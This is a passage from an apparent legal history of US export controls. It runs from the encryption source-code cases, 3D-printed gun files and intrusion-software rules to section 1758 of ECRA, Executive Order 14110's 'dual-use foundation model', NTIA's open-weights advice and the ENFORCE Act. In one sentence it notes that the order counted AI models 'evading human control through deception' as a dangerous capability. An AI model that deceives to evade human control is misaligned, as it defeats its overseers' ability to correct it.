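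Bernstein then challenged the amended rules. At a hearing in October 2002, the Justice Department's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, said officials did not want researchers at a conference to email them every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances and dismissed the case without deciding whether the amended rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her statement that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

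### Junger's course website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post online encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his material. Commerce placed four of his five programs in 5D002, the export classification for encryption software. It let him export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained 5D002 software. Junger did not apply for one.

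The district judge in Junger's case, James Gwin, ruled for the government in 1998. He called source code "purely functional" and held that the First Amendment did not protect it. He also held that, even if it did, the export rules were acceptable content-neutral restrictions.

In *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, reversed the lower court's ruling. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Source code was programmers' preferred means of communicating with each other, and the court held that the First Amendment protected it. The code's function did not remove that protection, but a judge should consider it when weighing the government's interest in regulating the code.

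Martin wrote that intermediate scrutiny would require the government to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". Richey had asked for much less in Karn's case. Under Martin's version, evidence that a cipher was already available abroad would seem relevant, since restricting the American copy might then prevent little harm.

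The Sixth Circuit did not rule on whether the licence requirement was constitutional. It said that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the evidence did not settle whether it did in this case. Because Commerce had meanwhile amended its rules, the court sent the case back for the district judge to decide whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge.

### What the cases settled

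In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit ruled in Bernstein's case that source code was speech and that the rules against publishing it were unconstitutional, but it withdrew the ruling that September. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's page about the case gives the May ruling as the outcome, and people often say that these cases established that "code is speech". MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, an encyclopedia entry, calls Patel's 1997 district court decision the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment, but a district court's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district.

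| Ruling | Was source code speech? | Test | Outcome | Force today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karn, district court in Washington, 1996 | Assumed, for code with comments | Intermediate scrutiny | Government won | Binds no other court |
| Bernstein, district court in California, 1996 and 1997 | Yes | *Freedman* safeguards | Bernstein won | Binds no other court |
| Bernstein, Ninth Circuit, 1999 | Yes, as cryptographers use it | *Freedman* safeguards on time and court review | Bernstein won | None: withdrawn |
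| Junger, district court in Ohio, 1998 | No | Upheld the rules as content-neutral | Government won | None: reversed |
| Junger, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Yes | Described intermediate scrutiny, did not apply it | Sent back | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |

In a comment that LinuxSecurity published after the dismissal of Bernstein's suit, Junger argued that his own case was the leading one, even though he had lost in the district court and Bernstein had won. He was right, though he overstated the holding by describing it as covering computer programs in general. The Sixth Circuit decided that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling binds federal trial judges in the circuit's four states and may persuade judges elsewhere.

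First Amendment protection also doesn't settle whether the government can restrict the export of code. Karn lost even though the judge assumed that his disk contained speech. No court in the three cases applied strict scrutiny, and no appeals court applied intermediate scrutiny to export licensing of source code. None decided the status of object code, and none considered a file that people cannot read at all, such as a set of model weights. The cases never reached the Supreme Court.

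### From licence to notice

On 14 January 2000, before the litigation was resolved, the Bureau of Export Administration published a rule that changed the treatment of public source code. The change was partly "to take into account" the open-source approach, in which programmers publish their code for others to use and improve (Federal Register, 2000). Such code could now be exported under License Exception TSU ("technology and software unrestricted") in § 740.13(e) of the EAR. The exception did not at first cover code whose authors charged a fee or royalty for its use in commercial products.

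To use the exception, a programmer emailed the government the code's internet address, or sent it a copy, by the time of export. Officials did not review the code first. By 2009, according to an archived Bureau of Industry and Security page, the exception also covered code under a royalty agreement and the corresponding object code, provided the object code was public too.

A notice lacks the features of a licence that had troubled Patel and Fletcher. The official who receives the email cannot refuse or delay publication, so a court has little to review. But the sender still has to tell the government about a publication, and Bernstein thought that burden serious enough to continue his lawsuit.

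Code under a licence exception also remained subject to the EAR. Exporters could not knowingly send it to countries under the strictest controls, which in the early years were the same seven that the key recovery rules had excluded. Building public code into a commercial product did not make the product exempt. A rule published in June 2002 clarified the review requirements for such products (Federal Register, 2002).

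Later amendments removed public encryption source code from the EAR entirely. The provision is now § 742.15(b), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items* sets out in full.

| Period | Posting encryption source code on an open website | Legal status of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | Unclear whether it was an export that needed a State Department licence | Munition |
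| December 1996 to January 2000 | Commerce licence, unless the site kept foreigners out | Dual-use item |
| From January 2000 | No licence; notice by the time of export | Dual-use item under License Exception TSU |
| From 2016 | No licence; notice | Outside the EAR once the notice was sent |
| From 2021 | No licence; notice only for "non-standard cryptography" | Outside the EAR, subject to that notice |

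Non-standard cryptography means, broadly, a method that no recognised standards body has adopted and that nobody has published. A programmer who posts a library based on the government's current standard cipher does not have to give notice, but one who posts a program built around an unpublished method of her own has to email its web address or a copy to both BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator. If she sent the web address, she must write again when the code moves, but not when she updates it at the same address. If she sent a copy, she must send a new one each time she changes how the encryption works.

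The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* gives open-source developers the same two-part test. The code must be publicly available, and it must either use standard cryptography or be covered by an emailed notice. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security still describes the email as a condition for public source code generally. The regulation is narrower and takes precedence, but a cautious developer who reads the guidance could easily send a notice that the regulation doesn't require. The guidance treats free mass-market apps differently. Making one public takes it outside the EAR only after its maker has classified it under the mass-market rules.

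The government never withdrew its argument that encryption software should be controlled for what it does rather than for the information it contains. Section 742.15 of the Export Administration Regulations still opens with that rationale, taken from Executive Order 13026, but two paragraphs later it exempts publicly available source code that encrypts just as well.

### Why the government gave way

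The government changed the rule in January 2000 without a court order forcing it to. By then it had beaten Karn and Junger in the district courts, the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion in Bernstein's favour, and Patel's injunction was on hold. But a larger panel was due to rehear Bernstein's case and might have restored the ruling against the government. According to court papers listed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the government asked in October 1999 to postpone the argument, and the court moved it to 21 March 2000. The new rule came out nine weeks before that date and exempted what Bernstein and Junger wanted to do. Both appeals courts then sent their cases back without deciding whether licensing was constitutional. The timing is circumstantial evidence, but it makes litigation the most likely reason that public source code got its own exception when it did.

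Commercial pressure explains the rest of the rule, and the further changes of October 2000, better than litigation does. The Bureau of Export Administration allowed companies to sell finished encryption products of any strength to non-government users abroad, which neither Bernstein nor Junger had asked for. It also freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from the special encryption controls, under a change agreed with other governments. In October it relaxed the rules again to carry out a White House announcement about streamlining encryption exports. These measures mainly helped companies with products to sell, which had been complaining of lost business since the early 1990s. The administration had already cited the economic importance of encryption when it moved encryption items to Commerce in 1996.

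Foreign supply had the least direct influence. Richey refused to consider it, and Clinton's order rejected it as a reason for looser controls. It mattered mainly because it made the companies' complaints of lost sales credible. The argument was even stronger for source code, because once anyone abroad could download a program or scan it from a book, a licence requirement mostly burdened the American who wanted to publish it. Officials therefore gave up little by accepting an email instead.

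## Gun files and hacking tools as tests of the same categories, 2012–2021

By 2000 the government had stopped requiring licences for public encryption code, which operates inside a computer. A 3D printer file, by contrast, directs a machine to make a physical object. In 2012 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, founded Defense Distributed to design guns that people could print at home and to give the files away.

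### The Liberator

In May 2013 the company posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department wrote to Wilson that ten sets of files on his site, including the Liberator's, might contain technical data covered by the Munitions List. It told him to take them down until it had ruled on them through the commodity jurisdiction procedure. He did, but people had already downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

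The company asked for rulings that June and was still waiting when it sued in May 2015. Under the ITAR, it could not safely post anything while it waited. Bernstein had faced the same kind of delay over his cipher.

In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused by two votes to one to let the company publish while the case continued. The majority reasoned that nobody could recall the files if the company posted them and then lost, while waiting would only delay publication if it won. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech. Edith Jones, who dissented, considered the department's demand a prior restraint.

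The majority's comparison would favour the government in almost any dispute over a digital file, since nobody can reliably recall copies. It was also weaker for the Liberator, which could no longer be recalled, than for designs the company had not yet posted. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

The government settled in June 2018, although it had won at every stage until then. It agreed to let the company publish, to remove such files from the Munitions List, and to pay part of the company's legal costs. In July the State Department approved the files for unlimited public release. A group of states sued within days, and Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the approval before it could have much effect. In November 2019 he set the approval aside because the department had not given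 Congress the required notice or properly explained its change of position.

### Moving guns to the Commerce list

The settlement coincided with a larger plan to move export control of most ordinary guns from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), took effect on 9 March 2020. It covered non-automatic and semi-automatic rifles, pistols and revolvers, which the State Department had found had no inherently military function and gave no critical military advantage. Fully automatic weapons, silencers and magazines holding 50 rounds or more stayed on the Munitions List. Nearly all exports of guns on the Commerce list still needed government authorization.

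As a side effect of the move, a company could have removed the files for a printable pistol from export control by uploading them. BIS's May 2018 proposal would have applied the EAR's test for published material to gun files unchanged.

BIS received nearly 3,000 comments on the whole proposal. Critics of the publication test wrote that anyone with a 3D printer could avoid the checks on gun buyers and make weapons that police could not trace. A smaller group argued that control was impractical because books, magazines and websites already described firearms exhaustively, and some feared it would restrict their freedom of speech. BIS conceded that printed guns had little military usefulness. It justified control on foreign policy grounds instead, chiefly American efforts to stop arms trafficking and keep weapons from armed groups, and added a new paragraph to the publication rule.

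### How § 734.7(c) works

Paragraph (c) applies to software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. It covers files that someone has posted on the internet in an electronic format and that are "ready for insertion" into a machine that makes the item. The eCFR's two example formats are G-code, which lists a machine's movements, and AMF, which describes an object for a printer. A file that meets these conditions stays subject to the EAR no matter how many people have downloaded it.

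The table applies the wording to some simple cases.

| What somebody does | Does paragraph (c) keep the file under the EAR? |
|---|---|
| Prints plans for a pistol frame in a book | No |
| Posts an article explaining how the frame works | No |
| Posts G-code for the frame | Yes |
| Posts a design file that software can convert to G-code with little or no extra input | Yes, according to BIS guidance |
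| Posts a file for a ten-round magazine | No; a magazine is not a frame, receiver or complete firearm |
| Posts a file for a shotgun classified under 0A502 | No; the paragraph does not list that number |

Americans may also hand or mail the files to each other inside the United States, because no export takes place. BIS defended the distinction by arguing that these files are "functional in nature" and can make a machine produce a gun. The Clinton administration had made the same argument about encryption software, but BIS wrote the gun clause more narrowly, leaving out discussion of guns, printed plans and most gun parts.

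The word "ready" was the hardest drafting problem. Designers usually work with computer-aided design (CAD) files, which they convert into machine instructions before printing. If paragraph (c) covered only the converted file, a website could post the design and let readers convert it with one click. BIS therefore told the public that a licence was also required for any file that software could convert "with no or minimal additional information or manipulation", according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021). This reading prevents that evasion but stretches the text, and what counts as "minimal" depends on the software available. A conversion that now takes an engineer a day may later take a free program one second, which would bring an unchanged file under control.

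A clause that names specific products also has to be updated when the control lists change. A rule published in July 2026 moved certain silencers to the Commerce list (Federal Register, 2026), but as of that August, paragraph (c) did not mention silencers. Once the State Department no longer controls a silencer, a printable file for it would therefore seem to fall outside export control if somebody posts it.

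Paragraph (c), the gun clause, is still the closest existing model for controlling a functional file after publication. The encryption exclusion next to it began with a similar aim, but now requires at most an email before public source code is released from the EAR. The gun clause has no such exemption. People who later proposed a similar clause for model weights could copy its structure, though weights have no equivalent of its simplest element, a listed object that the file produces.

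### Who could challenge the rule

A second group of states sued over the 2020 transfer, and on 6 March, three days before it took effect, a federal court in Seattle blocked the State Department from transferring control of the files to Commerce. For more than a year, Commerce controlled the export of an ordinary pistol while State controlled the file for printing one. The Ninth Circuit ended this split in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing either the removal of items from the Munitions List or Commerce's new rule. Richey had relied on a similar bar when he refused to review the classification of Karn's disk, so such bars have protected government decisions both to keep a control and to relax one.

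Jurisdiction over the files moved to the Commerce Department on 26 May 2021. BIS then advised that files posted before that date also needed a licence, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). Posting a file early therefore did not give a company a permanent right to keep it online.

### New Jersey's own ban

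Export law does not regulate transfers between Americans within the United States, but in November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute certain digital gun files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. The law covers files that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, receiver, magazine or component. It covers more parts than § 734.7(c) and, unlike that rule, applies to distribution "by any means", including by mail.

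In February 2026, Defense Distributed lost its challenge to the law in the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". A court must look at the code's technical nature, its purpose, who is using it to communicate with whom, and what it communicates.

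Krause rejected the comparison that the Sixth Circuit had made in Junger's case between source code and a musical score. Music is always expressive, she wrote, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. She compared code instead to navigational charts, which courts have treated as technical tools even though they convey information. She also drew on a 2001 Second Circuit case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers could communicate through code, but upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

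Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argued that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. That may be right in the Third Circuit, which had not decided the question before, but Krause's test is harder to meet than the Sixth Circuit's.

The ruling left open whether gun files are purely functional. Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of file, including plain text about firearms law, without explaining which ones the statute covered or what ideas they expressed. The trial judge had invited it to add details, and it had declined. Krause therefore upheld his dismissal without deciding the status of CAD files or machine-ready ones. Her reasoning supports BIS's defence of § 734.7(c), but the case concerned a state law, and a plaintiff who supplied more detail could still argue that a particular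 design file is expressive.

The full Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but filed a response on 25 November after the justices asked for one. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), listed no decision at the start of December.

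### Intrusion software

In 2013, the year of the Liberator, the Wassenaar states agreed to control a group of hacking tools. Reporters and researchers had found European surveillance products in the hands of governments that spied on dissidents. The states defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software also had to extract or alter data, or change how a program normally runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

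The states controlled the systems and programs for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A company that sold the console for running an infection abroad was therefore exporting a controlled item, while a victim who crossed a border with an infected phone was not.

In May 2015, BIS proposed adopting these controls. An exporter would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. BIS also planned to generally refuse exports of tools that included exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner did not intend.

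Security researchers objected that the proposal would catch their ordinary defensive work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it is real, then explains it privately to the company that can fix it. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the company's engineers were in India, or were Indian citizens working in California, the researcher might need a licence before telling them. Google warned that it could need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences.

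The exclusion for published material made the problem worse. A researcher could avoid export control by posting an exploit for everyone, including criminals, but not by sending it privately to the one company able to fix the flaw. BIS received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical, and did not put the proposal into force. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar states to renegotiate the text.

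In December 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement's member states narrowed their controls on intrusion software. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them, and for "cyber incident response", which means sharing information needed to deal with an attack. They used the narrower phrase "command and control" in place of "operation" of intrusion software and "communication" with it. They also exempted programs limited to installing updates with the owner's permission. This removed much of the difficulty for security researchers, because the controls now depended partly on why somebody was sharing the information.

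### The 2021 rule and License Exception ACE

BIS published its new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. Its main entries cover hacking tools and mass surveillance equipment.

| ECCN | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems and equipment for generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software for the same purposes |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software, apart from the two exemptions agreed in 2017 |
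| 5A001.j | Equipment that searches traffic on a large internet network for particular people and maps their contacts |

Related entries cover the programs and know-how for making these items. BIS controlled them all for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, then created License Exception ACE, for "authorized cybersecurity exports", so that most legitimate trade would not need a licence. Whether an exporter can use ACE depends mainly on who will receive the tool and what they will do with it.

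| Recipient of a hacking tool in 4D004 | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Security company in Germany | Yes |
| Private bank or hospital in China | Yes |
| Other private company in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Government agency in China or Saudi Arabia | No |
| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | No |
| Anyone the exporter has reason to know will break into systems without permission | No |

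Banks, insurers and medical institutions get better treatment because they need to test their own defences. The exception gives defenders a lot of freedom, but exporters have to check several country lists and the definitions of government users and permitted purposes. A large security company can employ someone to do that, but an independent researcher with an unfamiliar foreign contact has a harder time, even if the exception covers what she wants to send.

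### File type or end user

BIS could base the gun clause on file type because a machine-ready file for a receiver has one obvious product. The technical definition of intrusion software worked badly by itself because attackers and defenders use the same methods. Someone could use a tool that evades antivirus software to test a bank's defences or to rob it, and the code alone doesn't show which. BIS therefore had to consider the recipient and the purpose.

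That solution works for a sale or a private email, where the sender usually knows something about the recipient, but not for an open website, where someone who posts a hacking tool cannot check each downloader. BIS did not extend the control to published tools, so an openly posted tool is outside the EAR even if it is downloaded by a government agency that could not have bought it under ACE. The gun clause keeps a small class of files under the EAR even when they are posted openly, but it requires permission before publication.

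Neither approach recovers copies that have already spread. BIS can act against an American who posts a gun file without a licence, and its guidance covers files that were online before 2021, but it can do little about an anonymous copy on a foreign server. The rules have had a clearer effect on Defense Distributed, the best-known supplier. The company mailed the files on memory cards and USB drives for part of 2018. Krause wrote that since 2020 it has sent them over encrypted connections after screening its visitors, and that it excludes people outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey. A newcomer can still look for the Liberator elsewhere.

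The end-user approach is weak in a different way, because a foreign company can develop and sell spyware without exporting anything from the United States. In November 2021, a few weeks after publishing the intrusion rule, BIS put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, on its Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to a named organisation. The listing limited NSO's access to American technology but did not require it to get a US licence to sell spyware it had developed in Israel.

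## How AI entered dual-use law, 2018–2024

The encryption, gun and hacking-tool controls covered kinds of file that already existed and that officials could describe. In August 2018, in section 1758 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817), Congress gave the government the harder task of finding technologies important to national security before they were on any control list. AI was among the first candidates.

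### What section 1758 requires

The section covers "emerging and foundational technologies", two terms that Congress left undefined. The President leads a standing process in which several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, identify technologies that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not already cover. They draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investment, and advice from outside experts. Under the U.S. Code, they must also take three factors into account:

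- how far other countries have developed the technology
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States
- how well the controls would limit its spread abroad

Suppose officials are considering whether to control exports of a speech recognition program. If foreign companies sell equally good programs, the first and third factors count against control. If the American developer funds its research from foreign sales, the second does too. But the statute doesn't say how much weight each factor carries, and no single factor rules out a control. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls*, a student article in a Berkeley law journal, that ECRA favours restraint because its statement of purpose allows controls only after "full consideration" of their economic impact. She also finds that courts generally uphold export decisions that serve a legitimate security interest.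 The factors therefore do more to restrain officials who take them seriously than to help a company that wants to sue.

Once officials have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must control it. The department chooses how strictly, but it must at least require a licence for any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China.

The department can also impose "interim controls" before it writes a permanent rule. The statute does not define the term, and its only example is informing a person that an export needs a licence, as an is-informed letter does. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic cited this provision, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

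The text leaves some doubt about how quickly the department can act. Interim controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the identification process must include a period for public comment. Read literally, the provision lets the department impose controls quickly only after that process is complete. The government could argue that an emergency power is of little use if officials must first wait for comments.

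Section 1758 has two exceptions that matter for AI. The department may not use the section to control anything described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), an emergency sanctions provision that protects trade in "informational materials" such as publications and films. It also need not require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers. The section does not prevent the State Department from designating the same technology as a munition.

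### The November 2018 notice

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by asking the public how to identify emerging technologies. Its notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The AI category had 11 entries, including neural networks and deep learning, computer vision, machine translation, voice cloning, AI chips, and "planning (e.g., scheduling, game playing)". Taken literally, the list covered chess programs and much of the computer science that universities teach.

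The notice imposed no controls, and its list of technologies did not include model weights. Most of the listed technology was already subject to the EAR but needed a licence only for embargoed countries, state supporters of terrorism, and restricted users or uses. BIS asked whether any specific technology within the categories warranted stricter controls, and it promised not to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research.

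Companies, academics and trade associations sent 246 responses. Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson summarised the larger companies' positions in *Defining “Emerging Technologies”*. Amazon objected that AI and machine learning were "ubiquitous" products of decades of development and so not emerging. Facebook described AI research as "inherently international". Google asked BIS to exempt deemed exports, because a licence requirement for foreign engineers in its American offices would make them harder to recruit. Microsoft proposed controls on particular users and uses, the approach BIS later took with hacking tools in License Exception ACE.

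These companies had a commercial interest, but a research centre at Georgetown University that studied AI and security reached a similar conclusion. Its director, Matheny (2019), told the Commerce Department that controls on AI software would probably be counterproductive, because software is easy to copy and steal and because the controls might drive away some of the immigrants who made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers. He also thought it impractical to list all the "models, architectures, parameter weights, and datasets" that make up AI. He argued that a vague rule would lead careful researchers to share too little and let reckless ones exploit the ambiguity. He made an exception for narrow controls on products that authoritarian governments could use for surveillance and censorship.

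Matheny's point about definition is a strong objection to a control on "neural networks" but a weaker one to a control on model weights, because a developer knows whether it has weights and roughly how much computing went into training them. His point about copying applies to both controls.

Matheny also advised against controlling AI chips. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used its own, and the machine became the world's fastest. He recommended controlling chipmaking equipment instead. In October 2022 BIS restricted both the equipment and the most advanced chips, so hardware came under broad AI controls more than two years before model weights did.

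### The satellite imagery control

The first AI software control after the notice was far narrower than the list. On 6 January 2020 BIS created ECCN 0D521 for a type of program that trains a neural network to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, and in point clouds, which are digital models of a surface. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), BIS controlled a program only if it did all of the following:

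1. It gave the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what the network should and should not look for.
2. It adjusted the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation, so that a truck facing north resembled one facing east.
3. It trained the network on both sets of examples.
4. It used the trained network to find matching objects in the imagery.

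The entry did not cover a program that did the same work from typed commands instead of a graphical interface. It also did not cover the trained network by itself, because it described the program that produced the network. BIS left the ordinary rule on published software in place, so a developer could take such a program out of the EAR by posting it openly.

The entry belonged to the temporary 0Y521 series, in which Y stands for any product letter from A to E. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the series in 2012 for items that seem to need control but fit no existing ECCN, much as Category XXI holds new items on the Munitions List. Before adding an item, Commerce must determine, with the agreement of the State and Defense departments, that it may give a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy justifies control. Under the bureau's *Revisions to the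 Export Administration Regulations* (2012), exporters need a licence for every country except Canada, and officials decide applications case by case. The only licence exception for 0D521 covered certain dealings with the US government.

An item stays in the series for one year. BIS can extend that twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international group. Any further extension needs a formal finding by the Under Secretary who heads BIS. If BIS neither extends the entry nor moves the item to a permanent ECCN, the item becomes EAR99.

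The United States proposed the imagery control to the Wassenaar states, but they did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore used both extensions. The second, its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), kept the control in force until 6 January 2023.

The control appears to have lapsed on that date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the entry in June 2026, but it gave January 2023 as the date the software would become EAR99 and showed no later amendment. The same table still lists an epoxy whose date passed in 2016, so a listing does not mean that a control is still in force.

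The series remains available. Mayer Brown suggested in June 2026 that BIS could use it to publish technical thresholds for AI models of concern, which would give every developer the same rule instead of letters to individual companies.

### Why the list produced so little

According to Cremean, the agencies declined to impose broad controls on AI software because many would not have worked. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a congressional commission's report, is more critical. Nearly three years after ECRA became law, the Commerce Department had neither finished its list of emerging technologies nor explained its method for choosing them. The department's expert committee first met under its new mandate in May 2020.

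BIS could act when it had precise descriptions. In June 2020 it imposed controls on 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, which came from international negotiations, not the 2018 notice. By September 2021 it had controlled about 40 emerging technologies in total, according to Export Compliance Daily (2021), but no foundational ones. Nobody had a comparably precise description of most of the AI category. Cremean and Rafaelof may therefore both be right, but Rafaelof could point to missed work, while Cremean infers the agencies' reasons largely from their actions.

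The delay also affected foreign investment. A technology identified under section 1758 automatically counts as a "critical technology", and investors must notify the government of certain deals involving one. Rafaelof cited an estimate that American AI start-ups received just over $17 billion from abroad in 2019 and 2020. If the list had been finished, investors would probably have had to notify the government of some of those deals.

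In May 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped trying to separate emerging from foundational technologies, because the sorting had sometimes delayed controls. Its *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule on four marine toxins, showed the difficulty. The toxins occur in nature and are hardly emerging technologies, but new methods of making them are. BIS now calls both kinds "Section 1758 technologies". Section 1758 remains in force.

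### A second meaning of "dual-use"

In October 2023 President Biden used the term "dual-use" for a different purpose in Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, which defined a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. To be dual-use under the order, it also needed at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that include its weights) and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

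The order's examples of such performance were making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model that could easily be modified to do these things also qualified, even if its developer had added safeguards.

The order used compute, the number of calculations used in training, as a temporary trigger for reporting because a developer cannot know before training what a model will be able to do. The threshold was more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full capacity, and about 29 days at a more realistic 40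 per cent. A dangerous model trained with less compute could meet the definition but fall below the temporary threshold.

Companies above the trigger had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who possessed the weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, rather than ECRA.

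| | Dual-use item | Dual-use foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | ECRA and the EAR | Executive Order 14110 |
| Meaning of "dual-use" | Has civilian uses as well as military, terrorism, mass-destruction or law-enforcement uses | Is broadly useful and could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health |
| What triggers a duty | Export, reexport, transfer or release | Developing the model, or intending to |
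| Main duty | A licence, for some items and destinations | Reports to the Commerce Department |
| Effect of open publication | Usually ends control | Does not remove the model from the definition |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Revoked |

A company could therefore report a dual-use foundation model that had no ECCN of its own and then post the weights without an export licence. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not adopted that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Earlier that month, BIS had written the compute figure of 10²⁶ operations into export law to define the weights covered by ECCN 4E091.

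### The 2024 advice on open weights

Executive Order 14110 also asked for advice on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report advised the government not to restrict such weights for the time being, but to collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against set thresholds, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access, if the risks grew.

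The NTIA based this advice on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. If a model only repeats instructions available in a library, restricting its weights prevents little harm. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Restrictions would also have harmed researchers and small companies, who use open weights to study models, adapt them, and keep private data on their own machines.

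Monitoring may reveal that a model is dangerous too late, after people have already copied its weights. The NTIA's approach works best if closed models reach a dangerous capability first, so that officials have some months of warning before open models catch up. Its report was only advisory, and the order that had commissioned it was revoked within six months.

### The ENFORCE Act

Some members of Congress wanted to give BIS the power to restrict models. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and colleagues from both parties introduced the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act, or ENFORCE Act. The bill would have amended ECRA to authorise controls on "covered artificial intelligence systems". Until officials wrote a fuller definition, the term would have covered systems with much the same dangerous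 capabilities as those in Executive Order 14110, so criteria written for reporting requirements would have been used for export licensing.

The sponsors saw several gaps in existing law. ECRA did not mention AI systems, so a company could dispute whether its model was "technology" that BIS could control. The exception for informational materials might protect a model that anyone could download, which the bill was meant to prevent. ECRA also let BIS regulate what Americans do abroad in only a few fields, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military intelligence. An American engineer who helped a foreign laboratory train a dangerous model, without exporting any controlled item, could fall outside those fields. The bill would have added work on covered AI systems to them.

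BIS later acted on the first gap without waiting for Congress, when it created 4E091 and when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. These actions show that officials were willing to rely on the existing statute, but a court might disagree with them. The other two gaps were harder to close by regulation alone.

The committee approved the bill by a large majority on 22 May 2024, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

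## The control number for model weights, 2025–2026

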